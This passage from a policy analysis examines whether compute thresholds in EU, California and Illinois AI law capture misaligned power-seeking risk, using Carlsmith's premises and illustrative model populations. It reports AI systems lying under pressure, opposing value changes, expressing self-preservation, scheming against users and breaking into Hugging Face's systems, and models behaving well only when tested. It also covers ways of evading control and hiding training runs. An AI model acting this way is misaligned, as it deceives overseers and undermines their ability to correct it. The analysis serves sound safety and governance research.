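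This matters for premise 3 because a takeover requires a system to pursue the wrong goal competently over a long time. If advanced AI fails mostly through inconsistency, its failures will look more like industrial accidents. But variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when both bias and variance have fallen, so a larger share doesn't mean that the model has become more erratic overall. Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers, and they worry that bias would come to dominate in capable models if developers trained them on badly specified objectives. Carlsmith's argument is mainly about such objectives.

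| Study | Measure of scale | Behaviour | Change as scale increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Training compute, 27 models | Lying under pressure | More (−0.60 between compute and honesty) |
| *DeepSight* | Above or below 30 billion parameters | Dishonesty on three benchmarks | Less |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 4 billion to 671 billion parameters | Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning | More (+0.67) |
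| Eshuijs and colleagues | 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters | Exploiting vulnerable users | Less in one setting (−0.84), more in two (+0.81 and +0.72) |
| *Utility Engineering* | Score on a knowledge exam | Opposition to changes in its values | More |
| *Utility Engineering* | Score on a knowledge exam | Preference for coercive power | Less |
| Xu and colleagues | Scores on capability benchmarks | Deception under inducement | Less with tools, slightly more in coding, unclear in long tasks |
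| Hägele and colleagues | Parameters, up to 32 billion | Inconsistent share of errors | Less on easy questions, the same or more on hard ones |

Most of these studies use parameter counts or benchmark scores in place of training compute. Parameter count is an imperfect substitute, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of data. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* notes that most comparisons cover only two to five model sizes within one family. Companies do not publish training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders would have to guess it to repeat Ren and colleagues' test on these models.

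The link between training compute and premise 3 is therefore unknown. If crossing a trigger raised the premise's probability from 40% to 50%, Carlsmith's product would rise to 6.4%. If it lowered the probability to 30%, the product would fall to 3.9%. A regulator can't tell from current evidence which of these to expect, and none of the studies measures the gap in difficulty that the premise describes.

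### Deployment and disempowerment

Premises 4 and 5 concern what happens once people run the systems, so inference compute matters more than training compute. It limits how many copies can run at once and how fast each can work:

number of copies × speed of each = available hardware ÷ compute one copy needs at normal speed

In theory, 53,000 A100 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in a week, or about 1.7 × 10^19 operations a second. If, for illustration, one copy of an AI system needed 10^15 operations a second to work at human speed, the same chips could run about 16,500 copies at that speed. If the software could use the hardware well enough, they could instead run 165 copies at 100 times human speed. More copies could do more damage before anyone intervened, and faster ones would leave people less time to respond.

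Training compute is an indirect sign of how many copies of a model there could be, and more of it can suggest either more copies or fewer. The most efficient way to use more training compute is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so 100 times the compute allows ten times the parameters and ten times the data. The compute needed to run a model grows roughly with its parameters, so each copy of the larger model needs about ten times as much hardware.

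A fixed set of stolen or rented chips could therefore run only a tenth as many copies of the larger model. But a developer that completed the larger run in the same time must have had 100 times as much hardware, and could run ten times as many copies on it. Whether more training compute means more or fewer copies thus depends on where the system runs, which can't be determined from its training compute. Lower running costs may also have been one of OpenAI's reasons for keeping GPT-5's pre-training small. If so, the model with less training compute was also easier to run in large numbers.

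Inference compute can also affect disposition, even when training compute stays the same. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more desire for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, though most other models were stable. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

A high training cost could reduce the risk in premise 4 by limiting who can deploy the most capable systems, but this protection would be brief if cheaper open models catch up within a year. The damage would also depend on how widely people use a system and what access they give it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of public reports, found that incidents in which AI systems seemed to scheme against their users rose fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. The rise could reflect more capable models, wider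 use, a greater willingness to report incidents or a change in the models' dispositions. If use also grew fivefold, the rate per task would not have changed. Unlike a training total, data on inference would help separate these explanations.

For premise 5, people trying to regain control would need to find where a system was running and cut it off. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and finds that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings concern human adversaries, so they are only suggestive about an AI that hides its own activity, but they show that much depends on whether the operator cooperates. Training compute is weak evidence for both premises.

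### Catastrophe

Premise 6 is largely a question of ethics, so data on training compute could not settle the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters about it. The answer might depend on the values of the AI systems in charge, but that is a question about disposition, and the evidence on how compute affects disposition is unclear.

| Premise | How training compute could inform it | Main difficulty | Verdict |
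|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | Larger runs go with greater ability, and spending trends give a date | GPT-5 outperformed a model that probably used more compute | Strong over wide ranges, partial near the frontier |
| 2. Incentives | High costs favour the most lucrative products | Competition can also lead developers to use less compute | Weak |
| 3. Alignment harder | Scale could make training for good behaviour easier or harder | Studies disagree on the sign, and closed developers do not publish compute | Unknown |
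| 4. $1 trillion damage | High costs limit who can deploy the best systems | Cheaper models catch up, and use matters more | Weak |
| 5. Disempowerment | It hints at how much hardware the developer has | Copies and speed depend on inference compute | Weak |
| 6. Catastrophe | It doesn't | The premise is a question of value | None |

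## How much of the risk a compute trigger captures

Laws in Europe and the United States use compute triggers, but training compute is good evidence about only one of Carlsmith's six premises, that highly capable systems will be feasible to build. How much of the risk a trigger captures depends mostly on how many models below it are as capable as those above it, and on whether larger models behave better or worse than smaller ones.

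### What crossing the line requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which is a ground for classing it as a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also classify a model without a compute figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

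Developers should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that they will cross it. According to *Recital 112*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of that passage of the Act's preamble, this is practical because developers plan large training runs carefully and reserve the computing power in advance. They then have to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not present one. On that description, evidence that a capable model is well behaved would not be enough.

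California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the count includes later fine-tuning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing earlier in September, describes two levels of duty. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, summarise those assessments for each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks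 from its internal use of models.

Illinois chose the same compute threshold and the same revenue figure. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties, however high its revenue or capable its models. From 2028, a large developer above the compute threshold must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, a duty that California's legislators removed from their bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended law, which uses the same compute threshold.

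California and Illinois both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or other serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developers or users. Evading control is close to Carlsmith's misaligned power-seeking, but the damage threshold in his premise 4 is $1 trillion, a thousand times higher.

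### The dispute over compute thresholds

Supporters of compute triggers argue that a law needs some threshold to determine whom it covers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools". They point out that US labour law exempts businesses with revenue below $500,000 from some record-keeping, and that banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision. Neither threshold shows whether a particular business underpays its staff or a particular bank is unsound. Heim and Koessler argue similarly for using compute as an initial filter.

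Bommasani and colleagues also advise legislators to make thresholds easy to revise, including by replacing the metric itself. The EU gave this power to the Commission. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can enact them. An earlier version of California's bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust its scope by regulation.

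The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to *Beyond Training*, she holds that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore the capability a model gains from how people use it. The paper also cites Watson's proposal to replace the single compute threshold with a weighted set of measures. *Beyond Training* concludes that training compute is a useful first screen but cannot make up a regulatory system on its own.

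A first screen does not have to rank models by danger, so it can tolerate many of the problems Hooker describes. The AI Act sets a higher standard in Recital 111, which calls for thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Hooker's objection is serious under that standard, but its force against a first screen depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold.

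### Certainty about one premise

If a forecaster became certain of one of Carlsmith's premises and left the other five probabilities unchanged, the new total would be the product of all six divided by that premise's probability. Evidence about that premise alone could not raise the overall estimate any higher. The table gives these totals for Carlsmith's 2021 numbers and for the superforecasters' medians, whose product is 0.21%.

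| Premise that becomes certain | Carlsmith's multiplier | Carlsmith's new total | Superforecasters' multiplier | Superforecasters' new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 1.54 | 7.9% | 1.25 | 0.26% |
| 2. Incentives | 1.25 | 6.4% | 1.11 | 0.23% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 2.5 | 12.8% | 1.72 | 0.36% |
| 4. $1 trillion damage | 1.54 | 7.9% | 4 | 0.84% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 2.5 | 12.8% | 20 | 4.2% |
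| 6. Catastrophe | 1.05 | 5.4% | 2.5 | 0.52% |

The multiplier is largest for the premise that a forecaster doubts most. If the superforecasters were certain that premise 5 is true, their product would rise twentyfold, almost to Carlsmith's original figure. Training compute bears mainly on premise 1, so even perfect information from it would multiply Carlsmith's estimate by only 1.54 and the superforecasters' by only 1.25. Evidence on alignment difficulty could change Carlsmith's estimate more, and evidence on whether people can regain control could change the superforecasters' estimate far more.

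If premise 1, which concerns AI capability, proved false, Carlsmith's estimate would fall by 5.1 percentage points to zero. If it proved true, the estimate would rise by 2.8 points. For the superforecasters, the fall would be four times as large as the rise. Low compute could therefore lower either estimate by more than high compute could raise it. The true risk would not quite reach zero if premise 1 were false, because a few routes to catastrophe fall outside the premises.

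This imbalance depends on the premise's starting probability. At 50%, proving the premise true raises the risk estimate as much as proving it false lowers it, and below 50% the rise is larger. When a regulator judges one model instead of the whole world, the starting probability is low because most models are not APS systems. Proof that the model was an APS system would then raise its estimated risk by more points than proof of the opposite would lower it.

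A model that fails one condition in a chain of necessary conditions for takeover does not pose the danger the chain describes, while a model that meets that condition must still meet all the others. A regulator could therefore clear a model because it lacks a necessary capability, but could not conclude that a model is dangerous just because it has that capability. Low compute only makes it likely that a model lacks the capability, so the value of a compute trigger depends on how likely that is.

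### A population of 100 models

In a hypothetical population of 100 models, 20 are above a compute trigger and 80 are below it. Each model above the trigger has a 50% chance of being an APS system, and each model below has a 2% chance. The expected number of APS systems is therefore 10 above the trigger and 1.6 below it. If every APS system poses the same risk, the trigger captures 10 ÷ 11.6, or 86%, of the risk. Picking 20 models at random would capture 20% on average, so compute is a very useful guide in this population.

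Precision is much lower, because an APS system may have a harmless disposition or operators who give it little opportunity to do damage. Suppose that, for these reasons, only one APS system in ten is dangerous, regardless of its training compute. The 20 models above the line then include one dangerous model on average, so precision is 5%.

Raising the trigger cannot bring its precision above 10%, because even if every model above the line were certain to be an APS system, only one in ten would be dangerous. If the five largest models each have a 90% chance of being APS systems, a trigger that covered only those five would have a precision of 9%, and its capture would drop to 39%. More exact information about compute cannot raise the 10% limit, because the remaining uncertainty is about disposition and opportunity.

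The 10% is an average over possibilities that a regulator cannot yet tell apart. Developers use similar training methods, so a single flaw could make every APS system dangerous, and its absence could leave them all safe. If there were a 10% chance of such a flaw, average precision would still be 5%. But there would be a 90% chance that no models were dangerous, and a 10% chance that about half of those above the trigger were. A regulator who found one dangerous model would have good reason to suspect the others.

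The revenue test in the American laws lowers capture for the heavier duties. If four of the 20 models above the line came from companies with revenue below $500 million, those duties would cover 16 models, including eight APS systems, and their capture would be 69%. A young company with plenty of investment but few customers could have revenue that low, and this would not make its model safer.

Now suppose that each smaller model's chance of being an APS system rises from 2% to 10%. Eight APS systems are then below the line, and capture falls to 10 ÷ 18, or 56%. If the models' dispositions are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous model is below the line rises from 15% to 55%.

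Precision remains at 5% throughout because nothing has changed above the threshold. A regulator who examined only the models the trigger selected would see as many dangerous ones as before, and could conclude that the rule was working as well as ever even if capture had fallen by a third.

Capture depends as much on the number of smaller models as on how capable each one is. With 800 models below the line instead of 80, each with a 2% chance of being an APS system, the expected number of APS systems there would be 16, and capture would be only 38%. The example's number of models above the line is more realistic. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says a "handful" of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and cites analysts who project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. With 200 models above the line at the same illustrative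 odds, precision would still be 5%, but regulators would have ten times as many models to examine.

### If disposition varies with compute

The calculation so far is based on the assumption that an APS system is equally likely to be dangerous however much compute it took to train. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether scale makes models behave better or worse, so the table includes both possibilities. In the first row, an APS system has a 15% chance of being dangerous if it is above the line and a 5% chance if it is below. The last row reverses these figures, as might happen if the largest developers did more safety training. All the figures are illustrative.

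| Chance that an APS system is dangerous, above and below the line | Precision | Capture if 2% of smaller models are APS systems | Capture if 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 5% | 7.5% | 95% | 79% |
| 10% and 10% | 5% | 86% | 56% |
| 5% and 15% | 2.5% | 68% | 29% |

When few smaller models are highly capable, the trigger captures most of the risk in every row. Once smaller models catch up, it matters far more whether large models behave better or worse than smaller ones. In the right-hand column, the trigger captures 79% of the risk if large models behave worse and 29% if they behave better, which is only a little more than choosing 20 models at random would capture. The present uncertainty about how scale affects alignment is therefore tolerable for a compute trigger while the capability gap is wide, but becomes a serious problem as the gap narrows.

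The case in the last row would also give developers an incentive to train just below the line. If the duties above the line caused the better behaviour, a developer that did this would avoid them and produce a more dangerous model. Capture would then be low partly because the rule improved the models it covered. To distinguish this from a rule aimed at the wrong models, a regulator would need to compare how the covered models behaved before and after the rule.

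### How capable models end up below the line

Four developments could raise the chance that a model below the line is an APS system, and they call for different responses.

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), written at MIRI, cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP to produce today, ten times the American thresholds, developers could produce it with less than 10^26 FLOP after about two years and one month at the slower rate. At the faster rate, they could do so after about seven months, which is shorter than the interval between California's yearly reviews. The wide range of estimates also makes it hard to set a threshold that will last.

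The same improvements help the developers who use the most compute, so the most capable model at any time will probably still be above the threshold. This helps somewhat if a regulator wants to watch the leading companies. It helps less with takeover risk, because a model's ability to cause harm depends largely on its own capabilities and only partly on whether a better model exists elsewhere. The better model might help people defend themselves, or it might be misaligned too.

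Growing spending on training runs is a reason to raise the threshold instead, because a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are ordinary for their time. Erben and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommend raising the EU threshold tenfold and reviewing it periodically. That would spare developers of less capable models, but the presumption would miss more APS systems if algorithms kept improving. The EU's legislators asked for adjustments to reflect both better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which can require moving the threshold in opposite directions.

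Models can also stay below a compute trigger by using more compute when they run, which adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. That model would be a factor of 100 below the American thresholds and a factor of ten below the European one. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the direction fits the recent experience of developers who improved their models mainly through longer reasoning.

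Barnett points out a possible limit to this. If a model needs a lot of inference compute to become dangerous, only large clusters could run it that way, and governments can monitor those more easily than small ones. The limit weakens as chips improve, and it does not help under existing laws, which have no trigger for inference.

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can inherit much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small one on its answers. The Illinois definition counts the original training run and any later modification of the same model, so it covers a developer that fine-tunes an existing model past the threshold. It does not mention compute used to train a different model whose outputs became training data. A developer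 could therefore argue that the small model's total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold.

According to Technology's Legal Edge, the EU guidelines deal with part of this by counting smaller or more efficient variants as general-purpose models if the larger models they came from qualified. This rule determines whether the Act's basic duties apply to a variant, but not whether the variant poses systemic risk. Distillation also matters because small models are cheap to run and hard to recall. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

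Distributed training differs from the other three because it need not reduce compute. A developer splits one training run across many separate clusters. The total still exceeds the threshold and the developer still has legal duties, but outsiders are less likely to notice if it doesn't report the run. Barnett treats this mainly as a threat to a future regime that would ban training above a set amount of compute, but the same difficulty applies to rules that rely on developers' own reports. If two of the 20 models above the line in the illustrative population went unreported, the share of risk captured would fall from 86% to 78%.

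Cloud companies could help find such runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes classifiers that recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That figure applies when nobody is trying to hide the training, and accuracy falls when a developer spreads the training across several providers. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for the data transfers that distributed training produces. These measures would improve reporting, but they would not help with a model that really did take less compute to train.

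Lowering the trigger helps much only if the missed models are just below it. In the illustrative population, eight of the 80 smaller models are APS systems. If six of those eight are among the 20 largest of the 80, a lower trigger that also covers those 20 would capture 16 of the 18 APS systems (89%), with 4% precision. If the eight are spread evenly, it would capture only 12 (67%), with 3% precision. Gradual algorithmic progress tends to produce the first pattern, since models just below the trigger become capable before models far below it. Distillation and heavy use of inference can produce the second, so regulators who rely on lowering the trigger may do twice the work for little gain.

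### What the duties could reveal

A compute trigger can be more useful if it also requires developers to collect evidence about the other factors. Suppose the developers of the 20 models above the line must run a disposition test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. In the original illustrative population, the test would flag an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 harmless ones. Precision would be 30%, compared with at most 10% for compute alone, and the trigger and test together would capture 69% of the total risk.

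The result depends heavily on how good the test is. If capable models recognised the test and behaved well during it, so that it flagged only 30% of the dangerous ones, precision would fall to 14% and capture to 26%. An unflagged model would still have about a 4% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% before the test and a little over 1% after passing the better test, so treating it as safe would be a mistake.

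Current laws require less than this. In California and Illinois, a large developer's framework must describe how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework covers disposition mainly in the context of internal use, where it must address the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. According to the California committee's analysis, the bill sets no standard for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess the risks. A developer could therefore comply by testing its model's capabilities thoroughly while doing very little to test how it tends to behave.

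Illinois's auditors will not fill this gap, because they check whether the company has met its legal duties and do not test the model. *Beyond Training* cites a similar criticism of the EU's Act by Carey, who argues that it leaves private companies to define the risks they are supposed to control. One reason for this flexibility is that nobody yet has a reliable test for a tendency to seek power, and a mandatory test that models could recognise would give false comfort. But the laws could require developers to run and publish the best tests available without prescribing any one of them permanently.

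Incident reports may become the best evidence about models' dispositions that the law provides. California and Illinois both require developers to report a frontier model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 72 hours to report in Illinois and 15 days in California. The other reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, so only this kind could give an early warning without anyone being hurt.

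It is unclear how many warnings would qualify. OpenAI's agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and there were no reports of death or injury. Whether the incident would count under the Illinois definition would depend on whether the agents' unauthorised messages counted as deceiving the developer, whether the evaluation was designed to elicit that, and how much additional risk the incident demonstrated. A developer would have to judge this within days, and it has reasons to prefer the narrower reading.

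Forecasters outside government will see little of the detail in incident reports, because the states will publish them as anonymised annual totals, beginning in 2027 in California and 2029 in Illinois. These totals could still help to estimate premises 3 and 4 if they came with some measure of how much people had used the models, since forecasters could then calculate an incident rate. Neither law requires incident reports to include usage.

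Reporting is also required only for models above the compute threshold. Developers of smaller models may report incidents voluntarily, but a shortage of such reports could mean either that the models are safe or that incidents are going unreported. Without comparable data from models above and below the threshold, researchers cannot use the reports to determine whether models' dispositions improve or worsen with scale, and regulators cannot tell whether the trigger is capturing less of the risk.

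Regulators could get some of the missing evidence by testing a random sample of models below the compute threshold. In the illustrative population, if 2% of these models are APS systems, a sample of 20 has about a one in three chance of including at least one. If 10% are, the chance is close to nine in ten. Finding several APS systems in one sample would be strong evidence that the threshold needed to change, and the EU's scientific panel could alert the Commission to each of them. Under the California and Illinois definitions, the laws would still not cover a model below 10^26 operations, regardless of the test results.
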